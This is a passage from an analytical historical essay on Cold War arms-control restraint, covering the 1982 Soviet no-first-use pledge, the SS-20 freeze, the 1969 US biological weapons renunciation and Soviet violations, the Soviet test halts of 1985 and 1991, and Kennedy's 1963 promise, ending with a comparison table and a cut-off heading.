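In April 1982, Secretary of State Alexander Haig, a former NATO commander, explained in *Address by Secretary of State Haig* why NATO would not give up the option of first use. Since 1967 NATO's strategy had been flexible response. It would first meet an attack at the level the attacker chose, answering tanks with tanks and aircraft. If it was losing, it could escalate to nuclear weapons based in Europe, and then to long-range missiles in the United States. A Soviet leader who sent only tanks into West Germany would therefore still risk a nuclear war.

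If both sides renounced first use, NATO would lose this threat, while the Soviet Union would lose an option it needed less because it had more troops and tanks. Haig said that a no-first-use pledge was "tantamount to making Europe safe for conventional aggression". He told its supporters that they should also propose bringing back the draft, tripling the armed forces and putting the economy on a wartime footing.

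Haig gave no calculation to support the tripling. Bundy and his co-authors thought that Western analysts tended to exaggerate Soviet conventional strength and that "literally no one" knew what forces NATO would need. They accepted that NATO would need stronger forces, but thought these would be a bargain even if they meant raising military spending by more than NATO's usual target of 3% a year after inflation.

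How much deterrence NATO would have lost by making its own pledge also depends on whether Moscow would have believed it. Suppose that Soviet leaders valued a quick victory in West Germany at 10, a nuclear war at −500, and not attacking at 0. If *q* is the probability that NATO would use nuclear weapons, attacking is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 500*q* to them, which is less than zero once *q* is above about 2%. With these made-up values, a pledge would weaken deterrence only if Moscow was almost certain that NATO would keep it. The Reagan administration had little reason to expect Moscow to trust a Western pledge that much, since it did not trust Soviet promises itself.

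Haig's argument about the allies is more persuasive. West Germany had no nuclear weapons, shared a long border with the Soviet bloc, and would be the first battlefield in a war. Its people might believe an American no-first-use pledge even if Moscow didn't, and conclude that the United States would no longer risk nuclear war for them. Bundy and his co-authors saw this as the main political difficulty with their proposal. They wanted the United States to keep its promise to answer any nuclear attack on West Germany, and to contribute its share of any extra conventional forces.

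### The grounds for dismissal

Nobody could verify the pledge. The arms agreements of the 1970s limited things that satellites could count, such as silos and submarines. Brezhnev's pledge was about how Soviet leaders would behave in a war, and the first proof that they had broken it would be a nuclear explosion, by which time the proof would be no help.

The pledge also did not change Soviet forces. David Singer, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, told the student newspaper that the pledge was an important symbolic step but would mean much more if the Soviet Union redesigned its forces to match. The journalist Strobe Talbott had made a similar objection in TIME's *The Dilemma of Nuclear Doctrine*, when Brezhnev was still proposing that both superpowers renounce first use together. Talbott thought the largest Soviet missiles had little imaginable use except to attack American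 missiles in their silos. He also called the proposal "thoroughly loaded" because NATO relied on the threat of first use and the Soviet Union did not.

Many people in the West also thought that Brezhnev's pledge was aimed at their voters. Moscow did time its proposals with Western opinion in mind. In January 1983, two months before a West German election in which NATO's missiles were a major issue, the Warsaw Pact offered NATO a treaty renouncing military force. Kohan (1983), in *Communists*, judged that the Pact had tailored the offer to public opinion in Western Europe. Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, asked Moscow to follow its words with deeds.

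It is hard to argue both that the pledge served Soviet interests and that Moscow would readily break it. If no-first-use suited the side with more tanks, the Soviet Union had a good reason to keep its promise, because an army that is winning without nuclear weapons has no need to use them.

The two objections are compatible if Soviet commanders believed that NATO was about to use nuclear weapons, since they would then have had a strong motive to fire first. Talbott warned that in a crisis the Soviets might "go for their own nuclear guns all the more quickly" if they expected the Americans to exercise their first-use option. So the pledge was least reliable when NATO was losing a conventional war, because that was when NATO's strategy called for considering nuclear weapons.

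Like Brezhnev's promise in 1978 not to build neutron bombs, the pledge also revealed little about Soviet aims.

### The missile freeze

Western officials had already examined another Soviet promise that year. On 16 March 1982, Brezhnev announced that the Soviet Union would stop deploying SS-20 missiles in its European part as long as the United States made no "practical preparations" to deploy its own new missiles in Europe. The West could count SS-20s, so this promise was easier to test than the no-first-use pledge in June.

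In a statement the same day (Reagan Library, 1982), the White House said the offer was "neither unilateral, nor a moratorium". The freeze did not cover SS-20s east of the Urals, which could still hit Western Europe. The Soviet Union had also prepared sites for more missiles on both sides of the mountains. The White House complained that NATO had held back on such missiles for well over a decade, and that the Soviets had "simply exploited" this restraint.

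Edwin Meese, a White House counsellor, responded to the Soviet missile freeze by comparing Brezhnev to a football team that is 50 points ahead and wants to freeze the score. In NZPA-Reuter's *West sees Soviet missile freeze as propaganda ploy*, an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London was less dismissive. He said the freeze was partly propaganda but might also be an attempt to speed up the Geneva talks, because the Soviets seemed "desperately concerned" that things could break down.

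That November the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Truths of the Brezhnev Legacy* (1982) asserted that deployment had continued despite the freeze, but gave no numbers for the months since March. The following February, a British ministerial answer in Hansard (1983) reported that the Soviet Union had 300 SS-20s when Brezhnev spoke and 333 eleven months later. Over the same period it retired about 50 of its 300 older SS-4 and SS-5 missiles. The total number of missiles fell from 600 to about 583, but each SS-20 carried three warheads and each older missile one, so the number of warheads rose from 1,200 to about 1,250.

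These figures do not prove that Brezhnev broke his word. They cover the whole Soviet Union, and the minister gave the share of SS-20s facing west only for February 1983, when it was two-thirds, and not for the previous March. The extra 33 missiles may all have gone east of the Urals, where the freeze did not apply. Some may also have gone to unfinished bases. TIME's *A Soviet Walkout* reports that American officials called the freeze largely a fiction because Moscow had exempted more than 20 launching sites under construction. Brezhnev could have kept his own terms and still added missiles that threatened Western Europe. After that, Western officials had good reason to look for loopholes in the June pledge.

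### What the archives contain

When Germany reunified in 1990, its defence ministry took over about 25,000 classified documents that the East German army had not destroyed. The ministry's account of them, *Military Planning of the Warsaw Pact in Central Europe* (1992), describes numerous Warsaw Pact exercises in which commanders practised using nuclear weapons, either in a surprise first strike or in reply to one.

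In a 1980 exercise, a Soviet, a Polish and an East German army commander each had to report how he would conduct a nuclear war. The Soviet and East German forces on the main front would have had about 840 battlefield nuclear weapons, including 205 Scud missiles with a range of 320 kilometres, 380 FROG missiles with a range of 70 kilometres, and 255 bombs. Their main purpose was to break through NATO's defences.

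The clearest examples date from 1979 to 1981, before the pledge, so they can't show that Brezhnev was lying in 1982. The exercise papers contain no further operational plans for nuclear weapons for some time after 1981. Such plans reappear in 1988, and a 1989 exercise called for 76 nuclear weapons to devastate border areas in northern West Germany.

The gap might mean that Soviet planners took the pledge seriously, but the East Germans destroyed so many papers that missing plans prove little. Of the Soyuz exercises, only the one in 1983 left a full set of documents. At that exercise, Marshal Viktor Kulikov, the commander of the Warsaw Pact, said that a future war would go on until the enemy's total defeat, so planners had to take into account "the entire arsenal of weapons of mass destruction". His remark shows that commanders were still thinking about nuclear war a year after the pledge,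 but it doesn't show who would start one.

The files also contain nothing on how Soviet leaders would have decided to use nuclear weapons, and former East German officials said that the Soviet Union's allies learned nothing about its real plans outside the exercises.

Other evidence also points to early use. The National Security Archive (2005) described documents from across the Warsaw Pact showing a long-standing strategy of using nuclear weapons first, apparently to pre-empt a NATO attack. That same year Colonel General Matvei Burlakov, a former commander of Soviet forces in Germany, told an interviewer that the plan in the 1980s had been to strike first when tensions started to rise. *Dangerously Straining the System* (Maloney 2015) quotes him as saying, "Gromyko may have said one thing, but the military had other ideas."

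### Had Soviet planners turned away from first use?

Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who became chief of the General Staff in 1984, contradicted Burlakov. According to The Black Vault, he told American researchers that the Soviet Union had never intended to use nuclear weapons first. He acknowledged that a pre-emptive attack would bring an advantage in theory, but said neither side would win a nuclear war. His absolute denial is hard to reconcile with the exercises of 1979 to 1981, and Burlakov's account may be equally exaggerated in the other direction.

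Soviet military writing from the time partly supports Akhromeev. The historian Raymond Garthoff found that influential officers had endorsed mutual deterrence in the journal *Military Thought* while Soviet arms control policy was taking shape. They accepted that either side could devastate the other even after being struck first. FitzGerald, who cites Garthoff, traces a further change after a 1977 speech by Brezhnev. Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister, wrote in 1982 that the Soviet Union did not count on winning a nuclear war, and that this was a reason to refuse to use nuclear weapons first. In 1983 Ogarkov wrote that only the suicidal would gamble on a nuclear first strike. He wanted the armed forces to reorganise around new conventional weapons.

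These officers were writing for publication, so they may have been saying what the leadership wanted the West to hear. They were also often discussing an attack meant to disarm the other superpower. An officer could consider such an attack suicidal and still want to fire a short-range missile at a NATO airfield before its aircraft took off with nuclear bombs.

But the shift they described makes military sense. The plan for the 1983 exercise had Warsaw Pact troops reaching the French border within 13 to 15 days and the Spanish border within 35. An army that expected to advance that quickly would prefer that its enemy not use nuclear weapons. By 1982 Soviet commanders probably hoped to fight without nuclear weapons but were ready to use them first if they thought NATO was about to.

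If so, the West was right not to rely on the pledge, which might not have held in a crisis, when it mattered most. But the pledge was more than propaganda, because it reflected a real change in what Soviet officers thought nuclear weapons could achieve. That change would not have reassured West Germans, who would still have faced the threat of invasion by tanks.

### Russia takes the promise back

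In November 1993 the Russian defence minister, Pavel Grachev, announced that Russia had dropped its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. He argued that other nuclear powers, including France and the United States, had the same policy. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia Drops No-First-Use Pledge on Its Nuclear Weapons* reports that the new doctrine generally exempted countries that had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russian observers thought the exemption was meant to pressure Ukraine, which had not signed and still had Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory.

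Russia had restated the no-first-use pledge in a joint declaration with China in December 1992, only eleven months before abandoning it. Kozin's *Doctrine Under Dispute* lists that declaration and a presidential letter to the UN Security Council from January of the same year. Kozin was an arms control official in the Russian foreign ministry, so the government's own diplomats had a record of the promises it was abandoning.

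The Los Angeles Times' *New Hot Air After Old?* took Russia's reversal as confirmation that Brezhnev's pledge had been "no more than hot air to begin with". That goes too far, because by then the Warsaw Pact no longer existed and Russia's conventional forces had declined dramatically. The Belfer Center points out that NATO had relied on first use when it thought its own conventional forces were inferior, and that Russia did the same once its position had weakened.

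Russia's withdrawal of the pledge in 1993 supports the West's suspicion that Moscow had given up little by making it. The Soviet Union kept the pledge while it had the stronger army in Europe, and Russia dropped it when keeping it might have meant losing a war. A government could still have made the pledge sincerely in 1982 and dropped it in 1993 because it had become the weaker side.

### What would have made the pledge believable?

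Talmadge, Narang and Michelini (2024) argue in *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* that rivals believe a no-first-use pledge only if the two states already get on fairly well or the state making the pledge has no military ability to use nuclear weapons first against the other. They tested this theory on the Soviet, Chinese and Indian pledges and found that these conditions rarely arise. The Soviet Union met neither condition in 1982.

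Moscow could have moved towards the second by changing its forces. The FROG missiles could reach West Germany only from within 70 kilometres of the border, and the Scuds only from within 320. If Moscow had withdrawn both beyond those distances and stored their warheads separately, its armies would have had to bring them forward before using them to open an attack, and NATO might have seen the preparations in time to have some warning. The withdrawal would also have been some evidence that Moscow meant its pledge, because a government planning to break through NATO's defences with nuclear weapons would have been reluctant to make it.

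NATO would still have had reasons for doubt. The launchers were mobile, satellites could not reliably show where the warheads were, and aircraft could have brought the bombs back in hours. The Soviet Union could also have scrapped some of the large land-based missiles that threatened American silos. But it needed some long-range weapons to retaliate, and a missile that can retaliate can usually also be fired first. No nuclear power can completely meet the second condition while still deterring its rival, so Moscow could at most have made first use slower, more conspicuous and less useful.

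Cutting the number of Soviet tanks would have weakened NATO's main argument against making the same promise. It would not have made the Soviet promise more believable, because a weaker army would have given Moscow more reason to rely on nuclear weapons, as Russia later did.

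## What do the 1969 biological weapons renunciation and the 1985 Soviet test halt add?

The Soviet no-first-use pledge did not change Soviet forces, and nobody could verify it, so either weakness could explain why the West did not reciprocate. Two other episodes help to separate these explanations. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons entirely, but neither side could inspect the other, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme. In 1985 the Soviet Union stopped its nuclear tests, which outsiders could detect fairly well, but the United States kept testing.

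### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit future research to defence. Three months later he extended the renunciation to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) traces the decision through declassified records. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected criticism of the programmes to grow, and the Vietnam War was already adding to it. Nixon wanted credit for the result. The day after the announcement, he had National Security Adviser Henry Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it.

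The review also produced a security argument, which Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, summarised in an interview for PBS's *Plague War*. He said the United States was pioneering weapons that would let many other states, and even non-state groups, destroy it. It did not need these weapons because it had nuclear weapons to deter attack. Meselson called it a myth that the Americans had given up biological weapons because they were ineffective.

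Meselson argued that the United States would be safer if it gave up biological weapons, whatever Moscow did. An official State Department history describes Nixon's decision as unilateral but intended to help win Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of such weapons. Nixon also backed a British proposal for a treaty against possessing them, but he didn't make the destruction of American stocks depend on Senate approval or the treaty.

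That made the renunciation more substantial than a pledge, though not necessarily a strong signal of American aims. Even a government hostile to Moscow would give up a weapon it thought did its own side more harm than good.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union at first opposed the British proposal and wanted one treaty to cover chemical weapons as well. It changed its position in March 1971, and by August the two superpowers had agreed on a text. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

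The convention prohibited countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, but it provided no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could only appeal to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Tucker calls this remedy ineffective in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*. Historians disagree about whether the original British draft had provided for on-site inspection.

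Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the country's offensive programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, many of which belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. From 1975 the programme violated a treaty that the Soviet Union had helped to write.

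### Did Moscow think the renunciation was a trick?

Many people in the Soviet programme were told that the Americans were still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that all the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed had heard this at briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. When the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the tour was superficial. His complaint was reasonable, because a tour of old army buildings could not rule out that the work had moved elsewhere.

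American agencies had made the suspicion more plausible. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 this included the claim, passed through a double agent, that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

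Leitenberg considers the disinformation operation incomprehensibly foolish, but he concludes from his interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that it did not affect the decision to violate the convention. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) had reported a larger effect, based on the history he wrote with Zilinskas. In that account, the false stories may have encouraged the Soviet effort, and officials apparently increased production of at least one weapon because they thought the Americans were making it too. Both findings could be right if the disinformation influenced particular projects but not the decision to violate the convention.

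In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins in violation of Nixon's order. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped motivate the Soviet programme. They came more than three years after Moscow approved the expansion, so at most they helped justify continuing it.

Senior Soviet officials had better information than the scientists. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the Americans had stopped. Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence never found a site that might have housed a secret American programme. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, also concluded in his memoir, quoted in The New York Review of Books, that the men at the top had known the truth all along. He thought they had used the story of a secret American programme to give their staff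 "a sense of urgency". In December 1991, before Alibek toured American facilities, his superior ordered him to come back with evidence of weapons work whatever he saw, but he found none.

### Why the Soviet programme grew

In the late 1960s the Soviet biological weapons programme was small and had produced little of use. Some defence officials thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary, and Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's renunciation may have strengthened their case. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, wanted to keep it and probably answered that the Americans had moved their work to companies and universities, which his opponents could not have disproved.

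Smirnov had an ally in Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up in genetic engineering. He is credited with saying that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas says the remark may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists told him that Ovchinnikov cared more about influence and research money than about the weapons. This resembles the missile industry, where the makers' interests strongly influenced what the country built.

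Conflict with China was another motive for the Soviet programme, and American restraint could not have removed it. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and a significant share of the weapons scientists believed the programme's main target was China.

Some evidence also suggests that Soviet leaders wanted an advantage over the West. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the Soviet Union needed Western credits and technology for a while, but would keep up its military programmes and aim to gain the advantage by the mid-1980s. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, including the good chance of keeping the programme secret. A secret weapon cannot deter anyone, so this supports the view that the programme's backers hoped to surprise an enemy in war.

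Most likely, scientists and officers with something to gain promoted the Soviet programme, and leaders who wanted an advantage approved it because they did not expect anyone to find out. Fear of a hidden American programme seems to have mattered more for persuading doubters and motivating staff than for the decision itself. This account is partly inference, because the papers on the decision remain secret and most of the witnesses worked in the civilian branch, where even managers lacked the clearance to learn why the leadership had acted.

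The Soviet Union exploited American restraint when it used the convention as cover for enlarging its programme. It is much less certain that the renunciation caused the enlargement. Even if the Americans had kept their weapons, Ovchinnikov would have wanted his laboratories and the generals would have worried about China.

### How the secret came out

In April 1979 people living downwind of a military biological facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat for years. The outbreak raised suspicion in the West but did not reveal how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was.

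Western governments learned that in late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses internal Soviet papers to show what followed. The American and British ambassadors protested in Moscow on 14 May 1990. The next day the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent Gorbachev a very selective account of the programme. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

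Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than they had arrived. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when senior American and British officials pressed their Soviet counterparts to shut down the programme, without success. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it existed.

Detection took more than fourteen years, from the convention's entry into force to Pasechnik's defection. But faster detection might not have deterred Moscow much. Nixon's advisers had concluded that the United States was better off without these weapons, so a threat to make them again would have been hard to believe. Washington would have had to threaten something else, such as withholding the trade and credits that Brezhnev wanted.

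Asking for inspections would have helped in a different way. Moscow had resisted foreign inspectors during the test-ban talks and would probably have refused to let them into its biological laboratories in 1972. A refusal would have left Western governments less confident that Moscow had matched their restraint, though it would not have proved that Moscow had a weapons programme.

Meselson's argument held up reasonably well despite the Soviet cheating. Leitenberg found that almost every line of research in the expanded Soviet programme followed work already discernible in the American programme before 1969. If the Americans had continued their research, they might well have given Soviet scientists more to copy.

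### Gorbachev stops testing

In late July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined it.

The United States did not join, but Gorbachev kept extending the halt. In January 1986 he added three months and said that the Soviet Union would accept on-site inspection of a test ban. In March he promised not to test until the next American test. That test took place on 10 April, and the Soviet government declared itself free to resume but did not. In May, less than three weeks after the nuclear accident at Chernobyl, Gorbachev extended the halt to August, and he later extended it to the end of the year. In December the Soviet government announced that it would resume after the first American test of 1987. The United States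 tested on 3 February, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February. The United States had carried out about two dozen tests during the halt.

The Reagan administration gave several reasons for refusing, including that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests and could easily pause. Eisenhower had made a similar complaint in 1958. The objection was fair for a five-month halt, but it weakened with each extension. By the end, Soviet laboratories had gone almost nineteen months without a test while their rivals kept testing.

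The administration also said it could not adequately verify limits on testing. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, and American officials suspected that some Soviet tests had been larger. In July 1985 Reagan invited Soviet experts to measure an explosion in Nevada. In March 1986 he proposed measuring explosions with a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave would crush the cable, and the speed of the crushing would show how large the explosion was. Because this method only measured the size of a test, it could not verify that a country had stopped testing.

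The most important reason was that the United States wanted to test. It was developing new warheads and studying a laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, for Reagan's missile defence plan. It also used tests to check that existing weapons were safe and reliable. The administration described a complete ban as a long-term goal and said the country would need tests for as long as it depended on nuclear weapons for its security.

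### Instruments near the Soviet test site

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist close to Gorbachev, arranged the Soviet side. History News Network's *Classified Soviet documents published in English at National Security Archive website* describes how he also defied military secrecy by taking Americans on tours of secret weapons sites.

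By July American seismologists had instruments running at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site. They later added two more stations. In about two months, a private group had placed foreign scientists with their own equipment deep inside the Soviet Union, something governments had failed to agree on in the Geneva talks of 1958 to 1962.

The stations could help confirm that the halt was real. They also recorded how well seismic waves travelled through the local rock, which scientists needed to know to estimate how small an explosion a larger network could detect. But the three stations covered only one region of a very large country, and when the Soviet Union resumed testing, its military required the Americans to switch off their instruments during the explosions.

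The administration did not change its policy. It had never based its refusal on a claim that the Soviet Union was secretly testing during the halt, so evidence of Soviet compliance did not address its main objection. Even with a perfect monitoring network, joining the halt would have meant giving up tests the United States wanted. In the terms used earlier, Washington behaved like a committed builder.

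Better verification did matter to people, many of them in Congress, who were prepared to stop testing if they could be sure the Soviet Union had stopped.

### The slower answer

In February 1986 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 148 for a resolution urging Reagan to resume talks on a complete test ban. In August it voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for a year for almost all tests above one kiloton, provided that the Soviet Union also refrained from such tests and accepted monitoring on its territory. The House was offering to match the Soviet halt on roughly the terms the private stations had shown to be possible.

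The offer never became law. In October, as Reagan prepared to meet Gorbachev in Iceland, House leaders dropped it in return for Reagan's promise to seek ratification of the 1974 treaty and a related one. Formal talks on testing began in late 1987, and the next year each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. The two treaties, which limited the size of tests but not their number, came into force in December 1990 with stricter verification.

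By then Soviet testing faced opposition at home from a protest movement that had formed in Kazakhstan in 1989. The last Soviet test took place in the Arctic in October 1990, and Kazakhstan's president closed the main test site in August 1991. On 5 October, Gorbachev announced a new one-year halt in the speech that answered Bush's withdrawal of shorter-range nuclear weapons. Russia continued the halt after the Soviet Union broke up.

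The United States went on testing for almost another year. In August 1992 the Senate voted 68 to 26 for a nine-month halt, to be followed by a limited number of tests and then a ban from late 1996 unless another country tested. Bush opposed the restrictions but signed them into law on 2 October because they were part of a spending bill he wanted. The last American test before the halt had been on 23 September. President Bill Clinton extended the halt the following year.

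### When does a late answer count?

The American testing halt of 1992 hardly counts as a match for the Soviet halt of 1985, because the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1987. The end of the Cold War had also removed much of the need for new warheads, and Congress might have restricted testing even without Gorbachev's halt. The Soviet halt helped mainly by giving opponents of testing in Congress a cause, practice in drafting conditions, and evidence that monitoring could work.

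The case for treating the US halt of 1992 as a match for the Soviet halt of *1991* is much stronger. Russia was still refraining from tests when Congress acted. The president wanted to continue testing, so the United States would probably not have stopped that autumn without the new law. Congress also tied the eventual ban to what other countries did. The collapse of the Soviet Union makes it hard to say how much the 1991 halt contributed, but a year's delay does not rule out a match if the first side's restraint is still in place and helped bring about the second's.

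A rival's quick response to restraint can be worth less than a late one. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention less than two and a half years after Nixon's announcement, and for more than a decade it appeared to have matched his renunciation, but it had kept a secret weapons programme. Yeltsin's 1992 promise to shut down the programme was not a late match either, because he made it under American pressure after a defector had exposed the programme, and the military laboratories remained off limits to outsiders.

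Domestic politics can eventually lead a state to match its rival's restraint, but this also requires people who know about the weapon and have some power to stop it. Congress knew about the American nuclear tests and controlled their funding. Very few Soviet officials knew about the biological programme, so hardly anyone could argue for ending it. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans and telling them that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation. The defence minister objected that this would contradict earlier Soviet denials, and a day later the foreign ministry backed down.

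## What distinguishes restraint that was matched from restraint that was not?

Gorbachev went almost nineteen months without a nuclear test while the United States kept testing. Twice, though, one superpower held back and the other soon followed. In June 1963 Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same, and eight weeks later both superpowers signed a treaty banning such tests. In autumn 1991 Bush announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals eight days later. Comparing these successes with the failures gives some idea of which features of a gesture affect whether the rival reciprocates.

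### Kennedy's promise of June 1963

After the moratorium collapsed, the two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, according to Burr and Montford. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought them close to nuclear war and made both more interested in a test ban. Shortly before Christmas, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that it was time "to put an end once and for all to nuclear tests" (American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013)).

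The two sides still disagreed about inspections. American officials thought eight to ten visits a year would deter secret underground tests, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three. A treaty that did not ban underground tests would avoid the problem. The United States had suggested such a treaty in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected the idea until late spring 1963.

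In a speech at American University on 10 June, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that high-level talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow. According to the State Department, he also said the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". The Council on Foreign Relations quotes his warning that this promise was "no substitute for a formal binding treaty". Fifteen months earlier he had vowed never again to offer a moratorium without inspection. This one had no inspectors either, but it covered only atmospheric tests, which were hard to hide.

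The promise required little change from the United States at first, because neither superpower had tested in the atmosphere since the end of 1962 and American underground tests could continue. Washington also kept the option of resuming atmospheric tests. A list of documents from the U.S. State Department shows that on 18 June officials were deciding on atmospheric tests overseas and improvements to a Pacific test base.

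Moscow responded quickly. Matthew Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, reports that the Soviet government stopped jamming American radio so its citizens could hear the speech, and printed the full text in its two main newspapers. Within about ten days the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. Bunn says the Soviet Union also paused its tests without announcing it. American officials could not be certain of this, and on 21 June Kennedy told the British prime minister about a second suspicious event near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. An underground explosion would not have breached Kennedy's condition, which covered only tests in the atmosphere.

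In July, American and British negotiators in Moscow set aside a Soviet proposal for a non-aggression pact and focused on a limited test ban. On 25 July they initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The three governments signed it on 5 August. Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that Kennedy's June speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt. The US Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

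Over the next several months, each side also announced cuts in military spending and in its production of uranium and plutonium for weapons, as well as small troop withdrawals from the front lines in Central Europe. The two sides consulted informally before each announcement but did not negotiate the details or check that the other had kept its word. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

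In "The Kennedy Experiment", the sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued that the sequence had stalled by the autumn for reasons on the American side. The administration worried that Western hopes were rising too fast, West Germany and other allies objected, and an election year was approaching. On this account, Kennedy's critics had been wrong to fear that Moscow would exploit American restraint. But the exchange probably lasted longer than Etzioni believed. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) points out that he missed further steps under President Johnson.

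### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, after telephoning Gorbachev to warn him, Bush announced on television that the United States would bring home its short-range nuclear weapons from around the world, except for a small force in Europe, and destroy most of them. It would also remove nuclear weapons from its surface ships and take its long-range bombers off alert. Bush asked for similar Soviet steps but did not make the American ones depend on them.

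Gorbachev called back on 5 October. The Soviet withdrawals matched the American ones and in some cases went further, according to History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). They covered more than 10,000 weapons and, according to the CIA's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991), affected almost 75% of Soviet short-range warheads. A text in the diary of Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev also lists a one-year halt to nuclear tests and a reduction of the armed forces by 700,000 people over five years.

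The CIA doubted that Gorbachev could carry all this out and expected him to ask for American help. It thought he had answered so quickly and generously mainly to impress Washington, because he needed to restore his authority after the failed August coup. Still, he did not need persuading. The National Security Archive (2016) notes that Bush's measures took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier.

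### The cases side by side

The table lists the Soviet and American halts in the 1958 moratorium separately, because the Soviet Union stopped testing first and the United States stopped seven months later. In each case, "the rival" is the country that had to decide how to respond.

| Restraint | Was there a stated condition? | Did it ask for something specific? | Could outsiders see compliance? | Was a substitute under way? | Did the rival want to stop? | Answer |
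|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, March 1958 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Only after its summer tests | Pocketed, then perhaps matched |
| American test suspension, October 1958 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes, until 1961 | Matched for almost three years, then exploited |
| American promise on atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Matched |
| American missile cap, 1966 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Pocketed |
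| American biological renunciation, 1969 | No | Not at first | No | No | No | Appeared to match, but exploited in secret |
| B-1 cancellation, 1977 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Dismissed and pocketed |
| Neutron bomb deferral, 1978 | Vague | No | Partly | Partly | No | Pocketed |
| Soviet no-first-use pledge, 1982 | No | Yes | No | Already had one | No | Dismissed |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | The president did not | Pocketed |
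| American short-range withdrawals, 1991 | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Matched |

Several entries are debatable. Test halts are listed as "mostly" visible because outsiders might have missed small underground explosions. In 1991, satellites could show that bombers had left alert, but not how many artillery shells remained in a bunker. Nixon asked for nothing specific when he renounced biological weapons, though he soon backed a treaty that required specific steps. The new warheads were only a partial substitute for the neutron bomb because they needed extra components to become neutron weapons.

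The no-first-use pledge doesn't fit the table well because it removed no weapon. The Soviet Union "already had" a substitute in the sense that its large tank armies could do much of what NATO needed nuclear weapons for. The missile cap may belong under "hardly noticed", because the ministries that built Soviet missiles had their own reasons to keep building them.

The column on what the rival wanted is the hardest to fill in. In 1978 Moscow was happy to do without neutron bombs, but Carter was hoping for fewer tanks or missiles, so the entry is "no". In 1985 Reagan wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons, while a majority in the House of Representatives was ready to stop. The entry for biological weapons rests mainly on witness accounts.

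### Which differences mattered?

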